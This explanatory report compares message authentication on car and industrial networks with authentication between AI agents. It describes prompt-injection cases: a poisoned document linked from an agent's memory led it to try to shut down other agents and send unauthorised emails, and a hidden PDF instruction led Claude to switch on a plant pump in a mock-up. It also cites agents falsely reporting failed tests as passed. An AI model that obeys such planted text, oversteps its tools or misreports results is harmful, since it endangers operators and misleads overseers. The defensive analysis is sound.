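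Such checks miss false values that are plausible. Stuxnet passed them because it replayed real measurements. The message that started the stolen RAV4s, "Key is validated", would also pass, because the car sends the same message when an owner uses a key. A receiver can do better by comparing a reading with another measurement of the same physical process. Hatami and colleagues argue for checks grounded in physics, but also show that some are too slow for machine control. One method authenticates recordings by the faint trace of the mains frequency in them and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, while a protective relay in an electricity grid may work on a 4-millisecond cycle.

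A frame is also limited to triggering behavior already programmed into the controller that receives it, unless it carries a diagnostic command or a software update. A false wheel speed can make the brake controller respond wrongly, but it can't give the controller a new task.

### Data and instructions in the same text

An agent's message has no such limits. It can report a fact, request an action and change how the reader should treat later messages, all in one paragraph. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, attributes prompt injection to language models' failure to reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. Developers have trained models to prioritize instructions from trusted positions in the input. According to the review, this training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and the evidence comes mainly from models that were not working as agents.

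*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case, taken from a study by Shapira and colleagues, in which an ordinary document became a source of commands. Someone who did not own an agent persuaded it to help write a "constitution", which the agent linked from its memory file. Outsiders could still edit the document, and later additions that looked like a list of holidays led the agent to try to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. A wheel-speed sensor can't do this to a brake controller, because no speed value can encode an instruction to obey the sensor from then on.

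*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to give agents something like a plausibility check. The method scores messages for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language. It uses a simple classifier for each quality, trained on a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of a text affects the model's processing. On more than 20,000 messages, the attention scores separated good messages from bad ones more clearly than ratings requested from GPT-4o. A monitor can block any message whose score crosses a set limit.

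The method should help with messages that are irrelevant, contradictory or at odds with common knowledge. It is of little help with the sentence "Ruth Keller approved a $120 refund for this order", which is clear, relevant and consistent whether or not it is true, so verifying it requires the shop's records.

A check on individual messages also misses harm that only appears when someone combines them. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, and in every run the professor's agent answered and also named the events in the calendar. Together, the answers gave the attacker the professor's schedule for the whole week.

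A second agent's approval is not always independent confirmation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that reaches both the agent making a recommendation and the agent auditing it, so the auditor approves whatever it receives.

### How far typed messages restore the bus-like case

A developer can require agents to send each other typed messages instead of prose, with named fields that each accept only certain values. The relay would then send an order number, an amount and the code of the approving manager. The payments agent's software could reject a message that contains an extra sentence, an amount above the price of the lamp, or a code that belongs to no manager.

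*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tests part of this idea in OpenClaw, an agent program. The researchers collected 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running on GPT-5-mini, then tested two changes, separately and together. One put messages between agents into JSON, a common format for structured data. The other split the work so that the agent reading untrusted material lacked the tools to act on it.

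| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Number out of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 649 |
| JSON messages only | 14.18% | 92 |
| Separate agents only | 0.31% | 2 |
| Both | 0% | 0 |

The format alone stopped about six in seven attacks, which the paper attributes to the loss of persuasive framing. Separating the agents was far more effective, because it works no matter how convincing the text is. But these attacks had worked on the old design, and an attacker who knew the new one could try to get a false but valid entry into a field.

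JSON fixes a message's outer structure, but a field called "summary" can still hold any sentence. Typed messages resemble bus frames only if every field has a narrow range of values, as an amount or a yes-or-no answer does. Many agents exist to handle material that doesn't fit such fields, including reports, complaints and program code.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a pattern that protects against some of this content. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model with tools handles that text only through a placeholder, without seeing it. Instructions in hostile text therefore can't reach the privileged model, but the text can still corrupt the content that the placeholder stands for. In a related pattern, where the agent plans all its actions in advance, a poisoned calendar entry can't redirect an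 email meant for a colleague, but it can change what the email says.

In the lamp case, a strict format would keep instructions in the ticket from reaching the payments agent. But the records agent could still read the false note and enter Keller's code and $120 in the right fields. That message would pass every range check, as a plausible but false wheel speed does. Where the subject allows typed formats, they limit what a message can contain, as a bus frame does, but a genuine sender can still pass on false values in either one.

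### An emailed document that switched on a pump

A public demonstration from 2025 connects the two settings. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a post on a blog about industrial control security, veganmosfet linked Anthropic's assistant Claude to a mock-up of WinCC, Siemens software for monitoring and controlling plants. The assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4, used an open-source MCP server that could read and write control values.

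In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant for plant work and email, and asks it to summarise an attached PDF. The visible text is a request for a salary review, but the file also contains an instruction that a human reader can't see. Claude summarised the PDF normally and, in the same answer, called the tool that writes control values and set the factory's main pump to "on". Claude really made this tool call, though the damage to machinery in the story is fictional.

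The assistant normally asks before it uses a tool, but in the scenario the engineer had grown tired of these requests and chosen to accept them all. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) calls this consent fatigue, in which people come to approve requests by reflex instead of judging them.

No software in the chain had a fault that an update could fix. The MCP server worked as designed, and the write reached the mock-up from an authorised client in the correct form, so message authentication would have accepted it. A range check would have accepted it too, since a pump's only two values, on and off, are both valid.

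The demonstration used only one assistant and a mock-up, so it doesn't measure spread between agents or show how a real plant would respond. In a follow-up that November, veganmosfet (2025) wrote a simple agent, connected it to a control application through MCP and had it fetch a hostile web page with several models in turn. All of them failed the test, so the weakness was not limited to one model. A real controller could still have kept the pump off, regardless of who sent the command, if its own program ruled out running the pump in that phase of operation.

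## Adding authentication to vehicle and industrial networks

Message authentication can keep out foreign devices, such as the one behind the RAV4's headlight, but it can't stop a harmful command from an authorised client. Standards for it now exist for both cars and industrial plants. The main difficulty in cars is fitting an authentication tag into an eight-byte frame, while in plants it is the cost and trouble of using the protection.

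### How SecOC protects a message

The car industry's standard for authenticating messages is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that sets common software standards. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) describes a protection that carmakers can add to older systems with little extra computing or traffic. SecOC therefore relies mainly on MACs, although it also allows digital signatures. Both the sending and the receiving unit need SecOC software.

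Each kind of protected message has a 16-bit data identifier and a freshness value, which is a counter or time stamp that only ever increases. With a counter, the sender works as follows:

1. It joins the data identifier, the data and the complete counter into one string of bits.
2. It computes a MAC over that string with the secret key. AUTOSAR's standard profiles use a method based on the AES cipher, which gives a 128-bit result.
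3. It keeps only the first bits of the MAC and the last bits of the counter, because the full values would not fit in the frame.
4. It sends the data, the counter fragment and the shortened tag.
5. It adds one to the counter.

With a 24-bit tag, the calculation is:

t = first 24 bits of MAC(k, identifier ‖ data ‖ complete counter)

The sign ‖ means that one value follows the other. The receiver works out the complete counter from the fragment, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. It passes the data on to the car's software only if the tags match.

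The identifier ties each tag to one kind of message. Without it, an attacker could take the tag from a harmless frame and attach it to a brake command containing the same data. The complete counter protects against replay, even though most of its bits are never sent.

### An example with a 24-bit tag

One of AUTOSAR's profiles combines a 24-bit tag with 8 bits of a counter. Together they take up four of the eight data bytes in a classic CAN frame. If a message needs more than the remaining four bytes, the sender can put the tag and counter bits into a second frame, which can repeat part of the first so that the receiver can match them. The message then takes two frames on a busy bus.

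Suppose a brake controller last accepted a wheel-speed frame with the counter at 1,000. Each frame carries only the counter's lowest eight bits, which give the remainder after dividing the counter by 256. The controller assumes the new counter is the smallest number above 1,000 with that remainder.

| Frame that arrives | Fragment | Counter the receiver tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1,001, the next in order | 233 | 1,001 | Accepted |
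| Number 1,030, after 29 lost frames | 6 | 1,030 | Accepted |
| Number 1,300, after 299 lost frames | 20 | 1,044, then 1,300 | Accepted on the second try |
| A recording of number 990 | 222 | 1,246 | Rejected |

The recording fails because its sender computed the tag with counter value 990, while the receiver checks it with 1,246. For frame 1,300, the receiver's first guess is wrong because the fragment has gone through more than a full cycle. After each failed check, the receiver tries the next possible counter value, and it discards the frame if it reaches the carmaker's limit on attempts without success.

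There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible tags, so a random tag has a 2⁻²⁴ chance of passing each comparison the receiver makes. An attacker sending 100 guesses a second would need about 47 hours on average to get one forged frame accepted, and would have to start again for the next. If the receiver tries three counter values for every frame, the average falls to about 16 hours.

Forging one wheel speed would still take many failed attempts, and a unit that counted failed checks would notice the attack within seconds. But the tag is much shorter than is normal in cryptography. AUTOSAR notes that NIST, the US standards institute, generally considers tags of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. A 64-bit tag would fill a classic CAN frame, leaving no room for the data.

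### When a receiver loses the counter

In this example, retries can handle a few hundred lost frames, but they are not enough when a unit loses its counter altogether, for instance because a mechanic has just replaced the unit.

AUTOSAR's profile for CAN, which follows a method from the Japanese industry group JASPAR, uses a master unit to keep the units' counters synchronized. The complete counter has 64 bits, but each frame carries only the last four, along with a 28-bit tag. The master regularly broadcasts the high part of the counter in an authenticated message, and the other units adopt it. Each sender counts its own messages in the low part, which restarts whenever the high part changes. A unit that loses synchronization waits for the next broadcast.

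Until the broadcast arrives, the unit has to discard genuine frames, which may be unsafe if it controls the steering. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* assesses the method against such safety constraints and finds deficiencies. It proposes a different profile that resynchronises faster when frames carry only part of the counter, and tests how long resynchronisation takes and how much traffic it adds.

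A counter must also never repeat a value under the same key, or recorded messages would become valid again. At 100 frames a second, a 32-bit counter would run out after about 497 days, much less than the life of a car. A 64-bit counter would last billions of years.

How well SecOC protects a car depends on its settings. One of AUTOSAR's profiles uses a 24-bit tag with no freshness value, so a recorded frame stays valid when replayed. AUTOSAR restricts this profile to cases where the units have no synchronised counter. Another setting lets a receiver accept messages that fail the authentication check.

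### What it costs to identify one sender

SecOC usually gives a group of units one shared key, so a compromised unit can still imitate the others. Wagner and colleagues cite an attack on a Tesla Model S in which researchers remotely took over the entertainment system and then controlled the car's acceleration.

One alternative is delayed key release, which a protocol called TESLA uses (it has no connection with the carmaker). The sender computes its tag with a key that nobody else knows yet. The receivers store the message, and the sender reveals the key a little later, when it has expired and is no longer any use for forgery. To show that the key is genuine, the sender prepares a chain of keys with a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

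K₀ = H(K₁), K₁ = H(K₂), K₂ = H(K₃), and so on

The receivers know K₀ from the start. When K₁ arrives, they apply H to it and check that the result is K₀, but they can't work out K₂ in advance. This identifies the sender without digital signatures. The scheme adds delay, and a brake controller can't wait for a later message before it accepts the current one. The keys also take up bandwidth.

ZBCAN, a 2023 proposal, authenticates senders by the timing of their frames instead of by data in them, so it takes no space in the frame. Each sender leaves secret gaps between its frames, and a central monitor that holds every sender's pattern destroys any frame that comes at the wrong moment. However, the scheme can delay messages by up to 25 milliseconds, and because it checks only timing, it doesn't detect an attacker changing bits in a genuine frame. If someone disconnects the monitor, the other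 units keep running without protection and have no way to detect that it is gone.

CAIBA, Wagner and colleagues' own scheme, also adds a device to the bus, called the authenticator. Each sender shares a source key with the authenticator alone. As in SecOC, the sender and receivers share a group key, but the authenticator doesn't have it. The sender computes one tag with each key and combines the tags with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. While the frame is still being transmitted, the authenticator computes the source tag itself and flips bits in the combined tag to remove it.

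In an example with four-bit tags, the engine controller's group tag is 1011 and its source tag is 0110, so it combines them and sends 1101. The authenticator combines 1101 with 0110, and the receivers read 1011, the correct group tag. A compromised radio posing as the engine controller has the group key and can compute 1011, but it doesn't have the engine controller's source key. If it sends 1011, the authenticator turns this into 1101 and the receivers reject the frame.

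| Scheme | Identifies the individual sender? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SecOC with a group key | No | Half of a classic frame's data, in the example above |
| Digital signature | Yes | At least 32 bytes per message, and heavy computation |
| TESLA | Yes, but late | Delay, stored messages and extra traffic for keys |
| ZBCAN | Only by timing | Delays of up to 25 ms and a monitor that can fail unnoticed |
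| CAIBA | Yes | An extra device, changed senders and space for a tag |

CAIBA requires no changes to receivers that already use SecOC. In a prototype, the bit flipping was more than 99.99% reliable, similar to standard CAN, on buses of 100 metres and more. Wagner and colleagues compare their design with many others and find a serious drawback in each, including schemes that the survey by Lotto and colleagues counts as secure. For example, LinAuth has to divide the limited space for tags among all the receivers, and CaCAN depends on a monitor that someone could disconnect unnoticed.

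CAIBA has almost no faults in this comparison, but the comparison has no category for extra hardware, which is CAIBA's main drawback. The authenticator is also one more device that can fail. If it does, receivers get tags that still contain the source tag, and they reject genuine frames. This failure would be obvious, unlike the silent loss of ZBCAN's monitor, but the car has to remain safe while genuine frames are being rejected.

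### Keys recovered from a Toyota steering unit

All these schemes assume that attackers can't get the keys. Melching and Hogan (2024) report in *My car, My keys* that they recovered SecOC keys from a 2021 model-year car by attacking its power steering unit. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) identifies the car as one of the first to use SecOC.

The two researchers wanted to run openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, on cars with SecOC, not to steal the cars. A MAC blocks an owner's equipment as well as a thief's because neither has the key, and only the carmaker decides who gets one.

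Every unit that checks protected messages holds a key that can also forge them. Car units end up in workshops, scrapyards and online auctions, so an attacker can buy one and take as long as needed to extract its key. A longer authentication tag would not prevent this, because it only makes the tag harder to guess. Storing keys in separate, protected hardware on the chip makes extraction harder.

The damage from a recovered key depends on how the carmaker distributes keys. If every car has its own key, an attacker has to extract it from the target car, which is of little use to a thief with only a few minutes at the kerb. If a whole model shared one key, a key extracted from a single scrapyard steering unit would work on every car of that model. Digital signatures would also limit the damage, because a receiver would hold only a public key, which can verify messages but not sign them.

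### Secure versions of the industrial protocols

Most industrial networks allow longer messages than CAN, so their designers could use standard security methods from the web. Modbus Security sends the traditional Modbus message inside a TLS connection. Before exchanging commands, the client and server each present a certificate, a signed statement that links a public key to a name and has an expiry date. Each then proves that it has the matching private key, and the two agree on temporary keys for the session. TLS uses those keys and a sequence number to protect every later message, so the receiver rejects forged, altered and replayed messages. The certificate can also state the client's role, so a server can let a display read values but not write them.

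Other protocols have similar versions:

| Protocol | Typical use | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Factories, heating, water and energy | Modbus Security |
| DNP3 | Electricity and water utilities | DNP3 Secure Authentication |
| CIP | Factory automation | CIP Security |
| BACnet | Heating, ventilation and other building systems | BACnet/SC |

DNP3 Secure Authentication lets a device challenge the sender of an important command to prove that it has the right key. Unlike TLS, it doesn't encrypt the traffic.

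CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. It finds that most OT networks still run without authentication or encryption. Even when newer equipment supports secure communication, owners often leave it off so that the equipment is easier to connect or works with older devices.

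### Why plants still don't use them

In February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, a study of this gap. MeriTalk reports that CISA said secure versions had been available "for over two decades". According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), CISA worked with equipment makers and standards bodies, and asked owners and operators what would motivate them to secure their communications and what got in the way. The people it interviewed worked in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture.

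Cost was a main obstacle to adding authentication. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did. Some manufacturers also charge a licence fee to turn the feature on, and the owner has to pay for training and a system to manage certificates. Many operators preferred to spend the money on separating and monitoring their networks, because those costs were easier to predict and justify.

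Operators also feared that older processors could not sign and check messages fast enough. IEC 61850, a family of standards for electricity substations, allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end. Another worry was that encryption might add more traffic than slow links to remote sites could carry. These concerns are not measured results, and some may be unfounded. CISA wants manufacturers to publish performance figures, which would help operators check whether a given device is fast enough.

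Certificates also caused worry because they expire. A receiver that enforces the expiry date could drop a critical safety message because someone forgot to renew the sender's certificate. Most of those interviewed found it difficult to run the public key infrastructure that issues, renews and cancels certificates, and they needed outside help. Operators look after the field devices and security staff look after the certificates, but in many plants neither group is fully responsible for renewing a certificate on a pump controller.

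Operators resisted partly because many of them mistakenly thought "secure communication" meant encrypting everything, which would make it harder to monitor traffic and find faults. Signing (CISA's term for both digital signatures and MACs) shows who sent a message and that nobody changed it, and without encryption anyone can still read it. For a command to open a valve, this protection usually matters more than secrecy.

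CISA's zero-trust guide also argues for signing on the grounds that an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages remain readable. This holds only if the receiver accepts expired certificates, since a receiver that requires a valid one will drop a signed message just as it would refuse an encrypted connection. Some operators were considering not enforcing expiry dates at first, which would keep the plant running but let an attacker use a stolen key for longer.

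GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes the gradual approach that CISA recommends. An owner first signs messages without encrypting them, and accepts even those that fail the signature check. A forged command still works in this phase, but the failed check leaves a record. Once false alarms are rare, the owner can start rejecting messages that fail. The approach gives priority to remote access, links between separate parts of a network, and changes to a device's software or control program.

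Both the Lviv attack and the American campaign of 2026 support that order. The controllers in the American cases would have been much harder to sabotage if they had accepted only authenticated program changes. In Lviv, a signature check might not have caught the older firmware, because a manufacturer's old versions can still have valid signatures. Installing old firmware is a replay attack that uses software instead of a message, so the controller also has to refuse version numbers lower than its own.

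The study relies on interviews with owners and operators, who may prefer to blame cost rather than neglect. Still, the obstacles they described are consistent with each other. A single owner pays for the upgrade now and gets an uncertain benefit later, while the equipment seems to work well without it. Separating the network is a real alternative, but GovWin IQ notes that attackers, including groups backed by the Chinese state, have repeatedly reached field networks that the owners believed were separate.

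### Gateways around old devices

Some controllers are too old or too slow to run any secure protocol, and replacing them may mean shutting down the plant. The owner can instead put a gateway in front of the controller. The gateway sets up an authenticated connection with the control room, checks incoming messages, and passes them on as ordinary Modbus. CISA calls this the next best solution where a secure protocol isn't available, because the cryptography runs outside the controller.

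Adding a gateway doesn't make the controller check who sent a command. Help Net Security points out that a gateway protects communications only on the stretch it covers, so anyone who can connect to the cable between the gateway and the controller can still send commands. The stolen RAV4s had a similar unprotected stretch just after the smart-key unit. If the gateway is in the same locked cabinet as the controller, only a few centimetres of cable are exposed, but if it is at the entrance to the building, every cable inside is exposed.

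### Whether agent protocols are heading for the same debt

Agent protocols are much younger than Modbus, so their developers could still avoid spending decades adding security afterwards. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) argues from the history of the internet that time is short. It calls the danger a security debt, meaning that if a protocol spreads before its designers build in security, every later improvement has to compete with an insecure version that works and that everyone already uses.

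The early internet also relied on trust. Its users were a small community of researchers, and its basic protocols had no way to verify the source address on a packet of data. In 1989 Steve Bellovin showed that an attacker could exploit this weakness to impersonate a trusted computer. Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to fixing such flaws into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include the work of installing new software without breaking old connections. Economic obstacles arise when a protection is affordable but brings little benefit until others adopt it.

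The paper's best example is HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's main protocol. Its standard appeared in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. The certificates it requires cost money and were notoriously hard to install. HTTPS became normal only after a free service, Let's Encrypt, automated the certificates, browsers began to warn users about unprotected sites, and the US government required HTTPS on its own websites. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit percentage adoption. The paper also cites IPv6, which dates from 1998 and took until recently to reach about half of internet users, but this is weaker evidence because its main purpose was to provide more addresses.

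About 15 months after MCP's launch, one count found more than 70,000 possible servers. The internet took roughly two decades to reach that many hosts. MCP's faster growth leaves less time to change the protocol before too many people depend on it.

Several of the obstacles that held back cars and plants hardly apply to agents, though:

| Obstacle | Cars and plants | Agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Room in the message | Eight bytes on classic CAN | Practically unlimited |
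| Time for the check | As little as 3 ms for the whole message | Small beside the time a model takes to reply |
| Replacing equipment | New hardware, sometimes after decades | Usually a software update |
| Managing keys and certificates | Costly, with unclear responsibility | Still necessary |
| Waiting for others to upgrade | Common where equipment has many makers | Common where agents have many makers |

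Agents have an advantage in the first three rows, since nobody has to cut a tag to 24 bits or remove a steering unit to protect a message between two agents. Websites had the same advantage, because a web server is software that its owner can update in an afternoon, and a web page has plenty of room for a signature. HTTPS still took most of two decades to become normal, so the factors in the last two rows can cause a long delay on their own.

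MCP has already updated its authorization quickly without removing an error-prone method. The optional authorization it added in March 2025 relied on clients registering themselves with a server, which many server developers lacked the expertise to implement correctly. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw in this step. The November 2025 version introduced a better method after eight months, a very short time by the standards of Modbus, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would continue to work.

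In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software libraries start local servers by running whatever command the client's settings contain, without checking it, so anyone able to alter those settings could run code on the computer. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers have to protect them. One proposed fix, starting only verified servers, would have stopped every existing local server of this type from launching until its developer supplied new documents.

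Anthropic's position is defensible, since most programs trust their own settings files. But similar reasoning left Modbus relying partly on the factory fence for its security. The assumption holds only as long as write access to the trusted place is limited to authorized people, and it becomes harder to drop as more servers depend on it.

Bucknall and colleagues go further than their evidence when they advise readers to expect at least as much difficulty with agent protocols as with the internet. They admit that they haven't shown that MCP has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one exist. Some changes may also be easier to make to MCP than they were to the internet. Many MCP servers use the same official libraries, so one change to a default setting can reach thousands of servers as developers update. MCP's two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol. Bucknall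 and colleagues criticise this arrangement as unaccountable, but it could speed up a security change, although the maintainers could also refuse one that didn't suit their employers.

A better reason for pessimism is that some weaknesses lie in the models. The paper mentions an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, which was harmless for 15 versions and then began copying users' emails to an outsider. A signature would have confirmed that the harmful version came from the same developer as the good ones. Bucknall and colleagues consider authentication essential for MCP but unlikely to be sufficient. A model's susceptibility to hostile text can also rise or fall with each new release.

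The risk that messages will stay unauthenticated for years also depends on who controls both ends of a connection. A company that runs all of its own agents can require signed messages almost immediately, much as a carmaker can introduce SecOC with a new model. Agents from different companies are like websites before 2017. A supplier whose agent refused unsigned orders would lose customers to one that accepted them, unless a large buyer, a regulator or the makers of the common software required everyone to sign.

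## Adding authentication to agent messages

A company adding signatures to its agent systems must first decide what to sign. It can sign an agent's description, each message, a customer's consent to a purchase, or a record of what happened, and each of these signatures proves something different to the receiver.

### Encrypted connections and signed agent cards

An encrypted connection lets a client check which server it has reached and keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists five ways for the server to identify the client: an API key, a password or token in the web request, two standards in which a separate login service issues tokens, and mutual TLS, in which the client also presents a certificate. Most of these require the client to send a secret that a thief could reuse, but mutual TLS does not.

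If an agent needs another credential during a task, Ghumare recommends sending it over a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it.

A2A also lets an agent's owner sign its card. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the first stable version of A2A, which includes signed cards, to March 2026. To check a card, the client converts it to a standard form, fetches the owner's public key and verifies the signature. The signature's header can give the key's web address, so an impostor could sign a false card and point the client to the impostor's own key. The client therefore needs to be configured in advance with the keys or addresses to accept.

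A substituted card can redirect calls, and according to AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to a framework for building multi-agent systems, it could also remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. In AG2, developers have to turn on card signing and card checking separately.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare more accurately describes them as protecting the card's integrity. The card's descriptions go into the client model's prompt, where they can act as hostile instructions. A signature doesn't help if the card's owner wrote those instructions, and the messages that follow the card are unsigned.

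### A signed request with a time limit

RFC 9421, a 2024 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how to sign individual web requests. The sender chooses which parts to sign, such as the destination address and certain headers. The signature can also cover the time of signing, an expiry time and a single-use number.

Under the standard, the sender signs the body of a request indirectly, by putting a hash of it in a header and signing that header. The receiver must check both that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the body that arrived. If it checks only the signature, someone could replace the body and the signature would still be valid.

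Suppose the relay signs its refund request at 14:00. The payments agent accepts requests for 300 seconds after signing and keeps a list of the numbers it has seen. Someone then sends copies of the request:

| When and where the copy arrives | Result |
|---|---|
| 14:02, at the payments agent | Refused, because the number is on the list |
| 14:06, at the payments agent | Refused, because the request is too old |
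| 14:02, at another agent | Refused, because the signature covers the payments agent's address |
| 14:04, after the payments agent restarted and lost its list | Accepted |

The signature still protects a request after the encrypted connection ends. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can read the request, but it can't change the signed parts without detection. Unsigned parts can still be changed, so the IETF advises receivers to trust only the signed parts and to consider removing sensitive unsigned ones.

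The IETF also warns that a developer may turn off signature checks while debugging and forget to turn them back on. Genuine requests work whether or not the checks are on, so only a test with an invalid signature would reveal the mistake. A receiver must decide whose signatures it accepts, because an attacker can add a valid signature using their own key.

The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* standard allows sender and receiver to share one secret key, but this has the same weakness as a SecOC group key, so the IETF prefers public-key signatures. The standard's introduction describes it as a set of tools that does not make an application secure by itself.

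Together, these checks let the payments agent verify that the relay wrote this request for this receiver within the last five minutes, and that the agent hasn't already acted on it, but they don't show whether Ruth Keller approved the refund.

### A signed mandate for a purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases made by agents. It assumes that whenever a language model handles communication for one side, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". The shop and the payment companies therefore need proof of the customer's consent that doesn't depend on trusting the agent.

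If a customer wants to buy another lamp, the shop first signs the checkout, which contains the items and the price. The customer's agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by software with no language model, where the customer sees the exact purchase and approves it. This produces two signed mandates, one for the shop and one for the payment companies. Both contain a hash of the checkout, so a checkout with a different price would no longer match them.

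The customer can also approve limits in advance, such as one lamp for up to $150, by signing an "open" mandate that contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a lamp, it uses its own key to sign a second mandate for the final purchase, then presents both. Ordinary software at the shop and the payment companies checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the customer's limits.

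An agent that has read a hostile web page can't exceed those limits, but it can still choose the worst lamp they allow. One rule also relies on the agent to wait for a rejection of one open mandate before presenting another, which is meant to prevent several purchases under the same consent. A compromised agent could ignore this rule, so someone on the receiving side has to track which mandates agents have already used.

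AP2 defines mandates for checkouts and payments, but not for refunds. It also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. The lamp case involves both a refund and a chain of agents.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages handle the refund

A relay that took Ruth Keller's approval from a forged note would pass the connection, card and message checks, because the relay itself would have signed the false claim. In *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages), published in October 2026, Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs proposes a remedy in which a claim can carry evidence that the sender could not have written.

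Ghosh's own example is a $120 refund for an order on which a person has approved refunds of up to $200. With Ruth Keller as that person, it works as follows:

1. The relay asks for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on this order for one hour. The request goes to a signer, a separate service that holds all the keys.
2. The signer asks Ruth Keller, who answers through her own account. It records the request and her answer in a log that the relay can't write to.
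3. The signer issues a signed grant with exactly the terms she approved.
4. The relay writes to the payments agent, asking for $120 and stating that she approved. It attaches the grant and the log records. The signer checks that the relay is using its own name, adds the time and a number used once, and signs the whole message.
5. The payments agent's software checks everything against public keys it already has, without contacting anyone. The amount is below the limit and the order matches, so it accepts the request.

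The log uses a Merkle tree, a structure that lets a receiver check one record without seeing the others. The signer hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

leaf = H(0 ‖ hash of the record)

parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The signer signs the root. To show that a record is in the log, the relay supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that record to the root. For n records, that is at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes. Ghosh's example uses a log of nine records and four hashes for each proof. With a million records, a proof would need 20. If anyone changes a record, its path no longer leads to the signed root.

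A record of Ruth Keller's "yes" is not enough, because an agent chooses the names of its own tool calls. The agent could give a harmless file request a name that suggests an approved refund and then ask her to approve it. The receiver requires three linked records: the action the agent requested, the question the signer asked her, and her answer. The receiver can also check that her approval covers the current request.

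Each claim gets one of three results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | Records from someone other than the agent show what the claim states | The log contains Ruth Keller's approval of this refund |
| Unproven | The evidence is missing, comes only from the agent, or doesn't settle the claim | The relay writes that she approved but attaches nothing |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, or its evidence is altered or doesn't support it | She approved a refund for another order |

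The receiver rejects a message if any claim fails verification. It treats an unproven claim as only the sender's word. The shop can configure the payments agent to refuse refunds without a proven approval. That would stop the forged-note attack, because Ruth Keller never answered a question about the refund and the log therefore has no answer from her.

The protocol can prove only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, a person approved something, an agent reached a web host, or an agent wrote a file. It can't prove that the lamp arrived broken. If the customer's convincing fake photograph persuaded Ruth Keller to approve the refund, the log would still prove that she approved it, whether or not she was right to.

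Grants also close a gap in A2A, whose rules don't stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. Under PCM, an agent may pass on a grant only if the grant permits it, and the new grant can only be equal or narrower. If S(grant) is the set of requests that a grant permits, then:

S(new grant) ⊆ S(original grant)

An agent with a $200 limit on one order could pass on a $150 limit for that order, but not a $250 limit or a grant that leaves out the order number. The signer checks this before signing, and the receiver checks the whole chain again.

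### The test with 712 false messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs of the software. In these runs, agents ran tests, fetched web pages from a local server, wrote files and asked test users for approval. Of the messages, 712 were false. Some described events that never happened or reported failed tests as passed. Others used altered records, repeated old messages, or claimed more authority than the sender had. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened, not by what a verifier concluded.

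The table shows how many messages a receiver would have accepted under each scheme:

| Scheme | False messages accepted, of 712 | Honest messages accepted, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 (100%) | 83 |
| A2A with signed cards | 712 (100%) | 83 |
| uAgents, a framework with signed messages | 702 (98.6%) | 83 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | 682 (95.8%) | 83 |
| SCITT, receipts from a public log | 550 (77.2%) | 83 |
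| Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's payment mandates | 509 (71.5%) | 67 |
| AP2 | 504 (70.8%) | 67 |
| PCM | 10 (1.4%) | 69, plus 12 accepted as unproven |

Signed cards caught nothing because the sender was a genuine agent with a genuine card. RFC 9421 caught only replays, since a dishonest or deceived agent can still sign a false statement. SCITT checks that a record is in a log, but not that the record supports the sender's claim. A receiver that applied AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together still accepted 365 false messages, or 51.3%.

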